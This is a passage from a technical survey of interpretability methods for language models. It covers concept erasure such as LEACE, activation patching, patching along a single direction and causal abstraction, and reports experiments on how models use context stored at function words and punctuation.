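*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a single formula. It relies on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the property. A linear probe's average score for plural subjects equals its score for the average plural vector, so if the plural and singular averages are equal, every linear probe gives both groups the same average score. The probe then can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the one used to train an ordinary linear probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still rank plural subjects above singular ones more often than chance, because equal averages do not make the two distributions identical.

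Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance, among edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and an added constant. For a property with two values, and a covariance matrix that has an inverse, its formula reduces to

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average plural vector minus the average singular one, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. The fraction measures how plural the vector looks to a linear probe. LEACE then moves the vector by that amount along the difference between the averages, whereas null-space projection moves it along the probe's own direction.

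In the example, the averages are $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, so LEACE changes only the first number:

| Subject | Original vector | After projecting out $(1,1)$ | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | $(1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(-1,1)$ |
| Plural | $(3,-1)$ | $(2,-2)$ | $(1,-1)$ |
| Singular | $(-1,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(1,-1)$ |
| Singular | $(-3,1)$ | $(-2,2)$ | $(-1,1)$ |

After LEACE, the plural subjects have the same two vectors as the singular subjects, and every subject keeps its second number. One step is enough because LEACE never has to remove more than one direction for a property with two values. Lasri and colleagues removed between 13 and 70 directions at each layer above the starting vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that, with a simpler method based on averages, a single projection prevented linear classification of gender about as well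 as 35 rounds of null-space projection and disturbed the other relations between words less.

LEACE avoids needless damage from a badly chosen direction, but it does not separate properties that are correlated on average. If most plural subjects in the data were inanimate, the two averages would also differ in the second number, and LEACE would have to change it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the labels of the main task, which protects a correlated feature the experimenter has specified.

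LEACE doesn't remove nonlinear information either. In the earlier example, where a subject is plural exactly when two numbers $a$ and $b$ are equal, the average vectors for singular and plural subjects are both zero. LEACE would therefore leave every vector unchanged, although a feed-forward step could compute perfectly whether the subject is plural. *LEACE* proposes a partial remedy, concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at every layer. If one layer turns leftover nonlinear information into a linear form, the next erasure removes it before a later layer can read it.

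### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues tested how complete and selective several interventions are in practice. An intervention is complete if it fully changes or removes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They used the agreement task with BERT and intervened at the blank. The interventions targeted the subject's number and were meant to preserve the number of another noun directly before the verb, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the old cabinet are on the table".

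They measured both qualities with validation probes. These were mostly neural networks, trained on data that the interventions had not used and in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, so that the probes had no reason to confuse them. If $\hat P$ is a validation probe's distribution over singular and plural after an erasure, completeness is

$$c = 1 - 2\,\delta(\hat P,\,U)$$

where $U$ gives each value a probability of 0.5, and $\delta$ is here the total variation distance, which for two values is the difference between the probabilities assigned to one of them. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. For interventions that try to turn plural into singular, completeness is simply the probability of "singular" afterwards. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's distribution for the other noun, divided by the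 largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention that does nothing scores badly despite its perfect selectivity.

Two of the six methods, null-space projection and RLACE, erase the property. RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal most hinders a linear probe. AlterRep uses the same probes as null-space projection, but after removing their directions it pushes the vector to the opposite side of each probe's boundary. At full strength in the two-number example, it would turn $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$ and then add $(-2,-2)$, which gives $(-1,-3)$. The last three methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, come from research on fooling classifiers. They make small changes to the vector until a neural probe predicts the opposite value.

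In the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | Linear erasure | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear reversal | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| PGD | Nonlinear reversal | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
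| AutoAttack | Nonlinear reversal | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |

Stronger settings generally made an intervention more complete and less selective. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two erasure methods were the least reliable at nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode grammatical number less linearly in its early and middle layers. If so, linear erasure is least informative in the layers where number passes from the noun to the verb.

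The low completeness of erasure may partly reflect a problem with the idea itself. Swapping "keys" for "key" gives a real sentence with the opposite number, but no English sentence has a subject without number. An erased vector therefore resembles nothing in the validation probe's training data, and the probe may give a confident answer where it should be undecided. BERT's later layers have never processed such vectors either, so a drop in accuracy after erasure may be due to the missing property or to the unfamiliarity of the vector.

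Reversing the property makes these two explanations easier to tell apart. At most strengths, applying AlterRep in the last layer reduced BERT's agreement accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero. General damage would make BERT's choices random, so many would still be correct. Instead, BERT chose the wrong verb form almost every time, as expected if it uses the subject's number encoded in the vector at the blank.

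## Testing use by replacing hidden states

AlterRep relies on trained probes, so its results depend on how good those probes are. Activation patching needs no probe because it takes the replacement vector from another sentence in which the property differs. It can also show at which layers later tokens still depend on the vectors of earlier ones. Busigin and Pinter used this method to study how models assemble words.

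### A pair of sentences that differ in one word

A left-to-right model should continue "The keys to the old cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the old cabinet" with "is". In the procedure described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on one of these texts and saves its vectors, then runs it on the other and overwrites a chosen vector with the saved one from the same layer and position. The remaining layers run as usual, and the experimenter compares the output with that of the unpatched runs. Repeating this for other layers and positions shows where a replacement changes the output.

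The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is a token's score before the final softmax, and the logit difference here is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Suppose it is +3 on the original text with "keys" and −1 on the altered text with "key". The experimenter now runs the altered text again, replaces the vector at "key" after layer 5 with the one for "keys", and gets +2. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

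$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{altered}}}{LD_{\text{original}}-LD_{\text{altered}}}=\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=\frac{3}{4}=75\%$$

A score of 0 means the patch has no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restores the original difference. The score can also be negative or exceed 1. In this example, the missing quarter probably comes from positions that the patch leaves unchanged and that already contained the singular information from "key" after the first five layers.

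The logit difference doesn't change when something raises the scores of both verbs equally, such as evidence that a verb comes next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the measure for this reason, and warns that probabilities can miss parts of a model that suppress the correct answer. The choice of measure also affects the size of the result. If "are" and "is" were the only options, the three logit differences above would give "are" probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88%. Measured by probability, the same patch would restore about 90% of the effect.

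Patching can only detect information that differs between the two texts. Swapping "keys" for "key" tests for grammatical number, while swapping "keys" for "letters" tests for the noun's identity. Information that both texts share, such as the fact that they are in English, stays the same whichever vector the experimenter replaces.

The method is well suited to determiners because the second "the" is the same word at the same position in both texts, so its two vectors can differ only in what attention brought in from "keys" or "key". If replacing that vector changes the predicted verb, later positions must be using the contextual information in it.

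Some studies corrupt the text with random noise instead of a different word. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares the two approaches, using noise three times the standard deviation of the starting vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer real texts, partly because a model can recover the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker than intended. Real texts also reduce a problem that erasure had, because they keep the vectors closer to those the model normally processes.

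### Necessity and sufficiency

The example above puts a vector from the original run into the altered one, which researchers call denoising. It tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the original behaviour. Noising goes the other way, putting a vector from the altered run into the original one, and tests whether the original vector is necessary. The two tests can give opposite results when more than one position is involved:

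| How the model uses two positions | Denoising one of them | Noising one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Restores the behaviour | Has no effect |
| Both are needed | Has no effect | Breaks the behaviour |

Suppose the vectors at "the" and "old" both encode the plural and the model can use either one. Noising only the vector at "the" would then change nothing, for the same reason that erasing number at a single position in BERT sometimes had no effect.

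Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the second row with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination of the two words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring just one of its inputs does not bring back "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output does, since that output already reflects the correct values of everything before it.

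A successful patch near the top of the model can mean very little. The prediction at "cabinet" depends only on the last layer's vector there, so replacing that vector always restores the original prediction. To find out how the information got there, experimenters can use path patching, which lets a replacement affect only one chosen later component. This shows whether a position gets the plural directly from "the" or through "old".

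A stricter test of sufficiency covers a whole proposed circuit at once. *A Implies B* (2024) uses this test on language models solving propositional logic problems. The model runs on an altered problem while every attention head outside the circuit keeps its value from the original problem. If the answer changes almost as much as it does when no heads are held fixed, the circuit's heads are enough to produce the change.

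Real models can also compensate for damage. Researchers have found backup heads that do little until an experimenter disables the head that normally performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. In that case, noising the main head would show only about 30% of its contribution.

### Several cues for the same answer

Ordinary text often gives the same information more than once. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, studied biographies in which two to six words reveal a person's gender before the pronoun the model has to predict. For example, "Ron Masak", "actor" and "He" all come before a missing "his". They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, each with 12 layers, to choose the pronoun, and kept only the examples the models got right.

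For each biography, they made a second version with every cue changed to the opposite gender. They then ran the original and replaced the value vector of one word at one layer with the one from the second version. A value vector is what a head copies from a position, $x_jW_V$ in the formula for attention. Replacing it changes what the head copies from the word without changing how much attention the word gets in that layer. They scored each replacement by how much it lowered the probability of the right pronoun.

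The first cue mattered most in BERT and the last one in GPT-2. But when GPT-2 had only two cues, the person's first and last names, the first mattered more; a last name gives little information about gender. A separate measure of how much each word contributes to the vector at the predicted position showed the same general pattern.

The effects were small when there were many cues. With six cues, replacing one at a single layer lowered the probability of the right pronoun by less than about two percentage points in either model. This is expected if the remaining cues are enough for the model to predict the pronoun, so the absolute size of the score is a poor measure of how much a model relies on gender cues as a whole.

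The study also doesn't show what information GPT-2 uses from the last cue. In the second version all cues have the opposite gender, so the vector at a late "her" differs from the one at "his" both in the word itself and in the information it carries from earlier cues. Changing only the earlier cues and patching the last one, whose word stays the same, would isolate the information from earlier cues, as patching "the" does in the example with "keys" and "key".

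### Moving a vector into an unrelated prompt

The replacement vector can come from an unrelated text. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single vector from one text and placed it in an unrelated prompt to test how much it encodes about the upcoming words in the original text. They used GPT-J-6B, a left-to-right model with 28 layers.

Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model continues with "New York City". Pal and colleagues saved the vector at "in" after a given layer. They then ran the model on a generic prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and replaced the last token's vector at the same layer with the saved one. Nothing in the generic prompt suggests New York, so if the model produces "New" and then "York", the saved vector must have encoded something about both words.

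Hand-written prompts worked poorly, so the researchers also trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors for each layer, leaving the model unchanged. With these prompts, the model predicted later words from the transplanted hidden state with more than 48% accuracy at the best layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of word pairs. Accuracy for the word after next peaked in the middle of the model, around layer 14, while accuracy for the next word peaked at the last layer. At layer 14, accuracy was 47.8% even when the hidden state came from a punctuation mark.

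In Pal and colleagues' test, the prompt also includes the actual next word when the model predicts the one after it, so the model is given "New" before it has to produce "York". This probably explains part of the trained prompts' advantage over linear probes, which received only the vector. But the extra word alone cannot explain the whole result, since the word-pair baseline does much worse.

The transplanted vector changes the output in the new prompt, so the model uses it there. But the vector from "in" could be sufficient to produce "York" in a prompt that offers no other source for it, yet unnecessary in the original text. There, once the model has produced "New", it can attend to "Madison Square Garden" again and work out "York" without reading anything from "in".

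The trained prompts weaken the evidence further because they act partly like a probe. They are trained to bring out whatever the vector contains, including information that the model might never retrieve when processing the original text. To test whether the model uses the vector in that text, an experimenter would have to replace the vector at "in", leave the other words unchanged, and check whether "York" becomes less likely. This test could still miss the vector's role if the model also draws on other sources.

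### How deep the model reads earlier tokens

Patching at different layers can show when later positions stop depending on the vectors of earlier ones. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared several ways of changing those vectors. They replaced them with random ones at some layer, as in the test on capital cities described earlier, and shuffled the numbers within each vector. They also "froze" a layer, so that all higher layers received the earlier tokens' vectors from that layer, with no further processing.

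Freezing and randomizing test different things. If a model still performs well when the earlier tokens' vectors are frozen from layer 16, its higher layers may still use those vectors, but they don't need any later updates to them. If it still performs well when the vectors are replaced with random ones from layer 22, the layers above that no longer need any information from the earlier tokens.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B on 194 questions about capitals, 1,000 questions about a paragraph of text and 100 news articles to summarize. Because these models did badly at arithmetic, they used Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, to add and subtract two or three single-digit numbers. All four models have 32 layers. The table gives the approximate part of the model in which each change does no harm:

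| Task | Model | Freezing | Random or shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama2, Mistral, Yi | Top 50% | Top 30% |
| Arithmetic | Llemma | Top 50% | Top 10% |
| Questions about a paragraph | Llama2 | From about layer 20 | From layers 25–27 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Yi | From layer 25 | Never fully harmless |
| Questions about a paragraph | Mistral | From layer 30 | Never fully harmless |
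| Summaries | Yi | Top layers | Top layers |
| Summaries | Llama2 | From about layer 20 | Substantial loss |
| Summaries | Mistral | Slight loss | Substantial loss |

On the capitals task, the layers between the halfway point and the top 30% apparently still read the earlier tokens, but the information they need from those tokens is already present by the middle of the model. The difference is larger for arithmetic, where the model depends on the numbers in the prompt almost to the last layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then mostly process it at the current position. The table supports this as a general tendency, but the boundary varies greatly with the task and the model, and on some tasks the earlier tokens matter through the last layer.

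They also replaced the vector for "Italy" with the vector for "France" from another prompt while a model processed "What is the capital of Italy?" In the lower layers, this changed the answer to "Paris". In about the top third of the layers, the answer stayed "Rome", so by then the model had already used the information from that position. Lasri and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, where erasing grammatical number at the noun had no effect after layer 8 of 12.

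Replacing a hidden state with a random vector might worsen the model's answers just because the vector is unlike the model's normal hidden states. The vector for "France" is an ordinary hidden state, and the model's answer changes to match it, so swapping it in gives better evidence of what information the model uses from that position, though only for one easy kind of question.

In a final test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped attention from a given layer upwards. This did about as much damage as shuffling on three of the four tasks. On arithmetic, accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they started from, even in the top layers, where random vectors had done no harm. They suggest that arithmetic needs every token throughout the model, but then random vectors should have done as much damage in those top layers. Skipping attention also removes what each position gets from attending to its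 own vector, which may explain the drop.

### Words that are read too early

If later tokens stop attending to a word after a certain layer, any context added to the word's hidden state beyond that layer comes too late for them to use. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) propose that this causes many errors in understanding context. They compare it to a race condition in computing, where two processes run in parallel but the result is correct only if one finishes before the other.

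Their test questions concern a word whose interpretation depends on an earlier cue. One text mentions a fishing rod and then a bank, and the model must say whether the bank is a geographical feature. To answer correctly, the model has to connect "bank" with the fishing rod before the question's tokens attend to the vector at "bank". Other questions concern capitals renamed in the text, or a soldier introduced earlier as somebody's grandmother.

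Each item has two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and counts as correct only if the model gets both right, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The main model was the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. Adding up to five unrelated sentences sharply reduced its accuracy on all three kinds of question, and Lepori and colleagues used these harder versions to look for the cause of the drop.

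They first looked for a critical window, the layers in which information passes from the text to the question. Attention to the key word peaked in the middle layers. When they converted the last token's vector at each layer directly into scores for "yes" and "no", the scores began to separate correct answers from wrong ones around layer 20. Then they blocked attention to chosen sentences, five layers at a time. Blocking the cue reduced accuracy and blocking the unrelated sentences improved it, but only in about the first half of the model.

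The second claim is that the model fails when the vector for the key word does not reflect the word's context by the end of that window. Lepori and colleagues tested this by placing the vector for "bank" in a prompt that asks the model to describe a word. The right meaning appeared in later layers when the text included unrelated sentences. It also appeared less often for questions that the model answered wrongly.

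Patching provides the causal evidence. In one experiment, the researchers ran the model on the easy text, which has no unrelated sentences, and took the vector for the key word. They then inserted it at the same layer while the model processed the harder text. This improved accuracy on all three kinds of question. In a second experiment, called backpatching, they used only the harder text and moved the word's vector from a later layer to an earlier one. This also helped, so the model had worked out the right meaning of the word, but at a layer where the question's tokens no longer used information from it.

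Backpatching also sends the vector through some layers a second time, and this extra computation might have caused the improvement. To rule this out, Lepori and colleagues held the moved vector constant through all layers between its new and original positions, and the improvement was similar. Adding random noise to the word's vector helped only slightly.

These improvements are an upper limit, because the researchers tried many layers for each item and counted a success if any choice made both answers correct. Choosing layers this way requires knowing the answers. The texts are also deliberately difficult. Still, the experiments change only the key word's vector, so they show that later tokens rely on the context in that vector as well as on the cue itself. A model can't pass information from later layers back to earlier ones in the same pass. For this kind of question, a probe that finds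 the right meaning of "bank" three quarters of the way through the layers would therefore find it too late for the model to use in its answer.

### Removing the prompt from the upper layers

If the upper layers rarely need the prompt, leaving it out of them would save a lot of computation on long texts. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPEED, a system based on this idea. SPEED processes the prompt in only the first $K$ of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Generated tokens still go through all the layers, but above layer $K$ they can attend only to generated tokens and, in the main version, to the marker at the start of the text.

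Oh and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions under this restriction, with the same data for each value of $K$, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. In an additional test, they also stopped the generated tokens from attending to one another above layer $K$:

| Layers that process the prompt | With start marker | Without start marker | With start marker, no attention between generated tokens |
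|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 51.4 | – | – |
| 28 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| 24 | 51.2 | 49.1 | 47.2 |
| 20 | 49.9 | 48.6 | – |
| 16 | 45.4 | 44.3 | – |

With the start marker kept, dropping the prompt from the top eight layers lowered the score by only 0.2 points, and Oh and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from such small differences. The marker comes before all the other tokens, so in a left-to-right model its vector contains no information about the prompt. It must help in some other way, probably by giving the attention heads a token to attend to when few others are available.

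Blocking attention between generated tokens in the same eight layers reduced performance by another 4 points. So attention in these layers is still useful, although the model hardly needs direct access to the prompt there. Each generated token has already attended to the prompt in the lower layers, so attention between generated tokens can also pass on information from the prompt indirectly. This might help explain why random vectors damaged summaries so much in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's study. They replaced the vectors of all earlier tokens, and in a summary many of those tokens belong to the model's own output.

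These models learned to work without the prompt in the upper layers. Oh and colleagues also imposed the restriction on a model trained with full access to the prompt. With $K=28$, its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining documents, barely changed (55.4% to 55.3%). With $K=24$, it fell to 37.5%, while a model trained for that cutoff, with the start marker, still reached 55.4%. The model without this training seems to have lacked the start marker, which may account for some of the loss. But the large difference between the two cutoffs suggests that it normally uses the prompt's vectors somewhere in layers 25 to 28.

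Summaries were more sensitive, and the score of the untrained version fell from 24.7 to 20.8 even with $K=28$. The usual training therefore produces a model that reads the prompt in later layers than it has to, which limits what SPEED's good results can show about ordinary models. O'Connor and Andreas's results have the same limit because they come from models retrained on altered text.

The amount of attention to the prompt is a poor guide to which layers read the important information from it. On reasoning and knowledge questions, the generated tokens gave the prompt the most attention in layer 1 but spread it widely. Their attention was most selective in layers 13 and 14. On programming tasks, attention was most selective in layer 3, and scores dropped less when $K$ was small. Oh and colleagues describe these measurements as a guide to choosing $K$ rather than as causal evidence.

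### Replacing only part of a vector

Replacing a whole vector shows that a position matters, but not which part of its vector carries the information. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction. If $\mathbf v$ is a vector of length 1, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the model's vectors on two texts, the patch changes $r_B$ to

$$r_B' = r_B + (\mathbf v^{\top} r_A-\mathbf v^{\top} r_B)\,\mathbf v$$

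The resulting vector has the value of $r_A$ along $\mathbf v$ and keeps everything else from $r_B$. If substituting it makes the model answer as it would on text A, this suggests that $\mathbf v$ encodes the relevant property and that the model uses it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. In a small example, the hidden state is a vector of two numbers. The first is $+1$ for plural subjects and $-1$ for singular ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0 in practice, although a positive value would make the model choose "are" and a negative one "is". The plural vector is therefore $(1,0)$ and the singular one $(-1,0)$, and neither affects the verb.

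Now patch the singular vector along the direction $\mathbf v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The two vectors differ by $\sqrt2$ in this direction, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,\mathbf v=(1,1)$:

$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second number is now positive, so the model chooses "are", as it would for a plural subject, but through a route it does not normally use. The first number differs between singular and plural subjects, and the patch transferred that difference to the second number, which is normally inactive. Replacing the whole vector gives $(1,0)$, which leaves the second number at 0 and does not change the verb.

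Such directions should be easy to find inside the feed-forward step. In GPT-2 Small, this step expands each vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers before $W_{\text{out}}$ reduces it to 768 again. At least 2,304 independent directions therefore have no effect on the output, and some of them probably correlate with the property. A search that looks only for directions that strongly affect the output can combine one of these correlated directions with a dormant direction.

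Makelov and colleagues found this in practice. In their task, the model reads a sentence in which John and Mary went to a store and John gave something to someone, and should complete it with "Mary". According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching the misleading direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while replacing all of that layer's activations increased it by 8%. The problem can't be detected from the size of the patched vector, because the change along one direction is never larger than the difference between the two original vectors.

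*Whose Effect Is It?* also mentions a 2024 reply by a group led by Zhengxuan Wu, which argues that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. The example with two numbers shows why there is room for disagreement. The second number, $y$, can also be described as half the difference between $x+y$ and $x-y$. Both of these quantities encode whether the subject is plural, and both influence the verb, but their influences normally cancel out. On this description, the patch changes a real part of the computation but not the part that normally cancels its influence.

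Makelov and colleagues accept that this alternative is possible, but they think it unlikely to be right in most cases. Their results suggest that a suitable direction exists in almost every feed-forward layer between two parts of a model that pass a property along. It would be strange if all of these layers represented the property and then cancelled it. The dispute is partly about what "uses" should mean. If it means that the direction contributes to the answer on ordinary text, then an effect that appears only when a patch separates two cancelling quantities does not count as use.

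Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching single directions. In the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the positions of the names, and they supported its role with further tests of the mechanism. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that patching this validated direction also has a larger effect than replacing the whole vector at its site, so comparing the two effects is not a complete safeguard. An experimenter who finds such a mismatch needs evidence about how the direction gets its information and which later components read it.

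### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

A more ambitious use of patching is to test whether a model follows a particular algorithm, such as first determining whether the subject is plural and then choosing the verb. The framework for such claims is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out as a common language for this field. The framework requires a map between the model's vectors and the algorithm's variables. The experimenter changes a variable through the map, lets the model continue, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm would give with the same change.

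Researchers usually allow only linear maps, in which a variable corresponds to one or more directions, although the theory does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, so passing the test would give no evidence about how the model works.

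Roughly, the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation. If every text gives a different vector, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for left-to-right models, a sufficiently complex map can recover the text from the vector and compute the algorithm's variable from the text. When the experimenter changes the variable, the map can select a vector that happens to produce the required output. This resembles the problem of a powerful probe that learns the task on its own, but here even intervening on the model does not solve it.

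Requiring linear maps would exclude such solutions, but it could also exclude the correct one, as in the earlier example where a subject is plural exactly when two numbers are equal. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better fit. They conclude that causal abstraction needs to be combined with an assumption about how models encode information.

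Replacing a whole vector at "the" with one from a matching sentence avoids this difficulty, because it needs no map. It can show that later positions use the information that differs between the two sentences, but not how the vector encodes that information. To test claims about the encoding, experimenters could borrow a control from probing and fit the same kind of map to an algorithm they know the model does not follow. If that algorithm passes the test about as well as the proposed one, the map is too flexible for the result to count as evidence.

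## Whether models rely on context held at function words and punctuation

Most of the patching experiments described so far replaced the vectors of content words or pieces of words. Researchers have also tested function words and punctuation, though punctuation far more than determiners. The least direct of these tests edits the text rather than the model's internal states.

### Deleting words from the text

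Razzhigaev and colleagues, whose decoder rebuilt the preceding text best from determiners and punctuation, also deleted such tokens from prompts and measured how often models still answered correctly on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k scatters a few simple facts through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

| Benchmark | Model | Full text | No articles | No punctuation | No stopwords |
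|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.398 | 0.386 | 0.391 | 0.347 |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | 0.423 | 0.413 | 0.411 | 0.359 |
| MMLU | Llama-3-8B | 0.430 | 0.415 | 0.419 | 0.365 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.362 | 0.356 | 0.348 | 0.332 |
| BABILong | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.420 | 0.386 | 0.377 | 0.334 |
| BABILong | Mistral-7B | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.322 | 0.324 |
| BABILong | Llama-3-8B | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.359 | 0.331 |
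| BABILong | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.366 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 0.326 |

Stopwords are common words such as "the", "an" and "and". Deleting all of them lowered MMLU scores by 3.0 to 6.5 percentage points, while deleting only the articles lowered them by 0.6 to 1.5. On BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B lost 3.4 points without articles. Llama-3-8B's score barely changed without articles (0.388 to 0.389) but fell 5.7 points without stopwords. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from deleting stopwords other than articles. The scores have no margins of error, so some of the smaller losses may be noise.

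Common stopword lists include "not", "before" and "where", and removing these words can change the answer to a question. To reduce this problem, Razzhigaev and colleagues also had GPT-4o delete stopwords and punctuation only where the meaning would stay the same. Accuracy still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and by 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong. On BABILong, this selective deletion hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B more than deleting every stopword and punctuation mark (accuracy of 0.308 against 0.322), even though it removed fewer tokens. This suggests that the losses don't reflect only the amount of stored context removed.

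Even when the meaning survives, deleting a word also removes a vector in which the model could have stored context, and it makes the text ungrammatical. "Keys to old cabinet are on table" reads like a headline, and a model has seen far less text of this kind in training. The model computes every later vector from this unusual sequence, so accuracy could fall even if it never stored anything at "the". O'Connor and Andreas avoided this problem by training new models on the altered text, and removing function words from the distant context then had very little effect.

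### Hiding tokens from attention

Another method leaves the text intact and controls which vectors later tokens can attend to. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this method on prompts with four solved examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. The model processed the solved examples as usual, but the tokens of the new case could attend to only some of the examples' vectors.

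They divided the tokens of the examples into three groups. Template tokens are the fixed parts, such as "Article:" and "Answer:". Stopword tokens, in their definition, are punctuation marks and conjunctions. Content tokens are the other words of the example texts. The labels of the examples, such as "Sports", were always visible. These are the average accuracies on six datasets, in percent:

| Model | No examples | Content tokens visible | Stopword tokens visible | Template tokens visible |
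|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.0 | 37.9 | 59.4 | 67.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.3 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 71.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 77.9 | 79.2 |

In the reverse test, hiding only the content tokens lowered the average for Llama 2 7B from 70.7 to about 67, so the model performs almost as well without direct access to the words that carry most of the examples' meaning. Bai and colleagues conclude that the template and stopword vectors already contain information from the content tokens. They support this with further tests that removed groups of tokens from the prompt altogether, so that the vectors of the remaining tokens could not contain information from them.

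These tokens also matter because they show the model what form the answer should take. With only the content tokens and labels visible, Llama 2 7B got 0.9% right on a news dataset with four categories, where guessing would give 25%. A model that only lacked information about the task would do no worse than guessing, so it was probably no longer answering with one of the four labels. Bai and colleagues also find that repetition and structural cues help make a token important. The results are therefore good evidence that later tokens read the vectors at punctuation and template tokens, but weaker evidence that they read stored context there. The results also do not isolate the effect of determiners.

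### Zeroing and swapping punctuation vectors

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether punctuation is necessary and sufficient for models to solve small logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The possible answers were true, false and unknown. They set vectors to zero at one layer at a time. To test necessity, they zeroed the vectors at the full stops and question mark, and to test sufficiency, they zeroed all the others.

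Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. In GPT-2, these were layers 7 to 11, counting from zero, where the question mark alone accounts for the result, because keeping only its vector preserved accuracy and zeroing only its vector destroyed it.

But the question mark is also the puzzle's last token, where a left-to-right model normally produces its answer. By the upper layers, that position may already contain most of the answer. If so, any last token would give the same result, just as replacing the last vector near the top of a model always restores the original prediction. The result for GPT-2's upper layers therefore shows little about punctuation itself.

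The full stops are more informative because they come earlier. In GPT-2 they were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. This suggests that later tokens use information from the full stops in those layers, along with information from other positions.

Zeroing, like erasure, gives the model vectors unlike any it normally processes, and one result shows that it does more than remove information. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark was left intact, but low when only the full stops were zeroed, which left the question mark and every other token intact. If zeroing only removed information, leaving more vectors intact should not have made the model worse. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. With the full stops still zeroed, accuracy gradually fell as they restored more of the other tokens, from one in 15 to four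 in five.

Fine-tuning is a second confound. Chauhan and colleagues trained all three models on these puzzles to between 93% and 96% accuracy before testing them. Every puzzle has the same layout of short sentences followed by a question, so the models may have learned to gather information at full stops because that works well on this dataset. The researchers also adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters but used LoRA, which makes much smaller changes, for DeepSeek and Gemma. The large difference between GPT-2 and the other two could come from the training method as well as from the models themselves.

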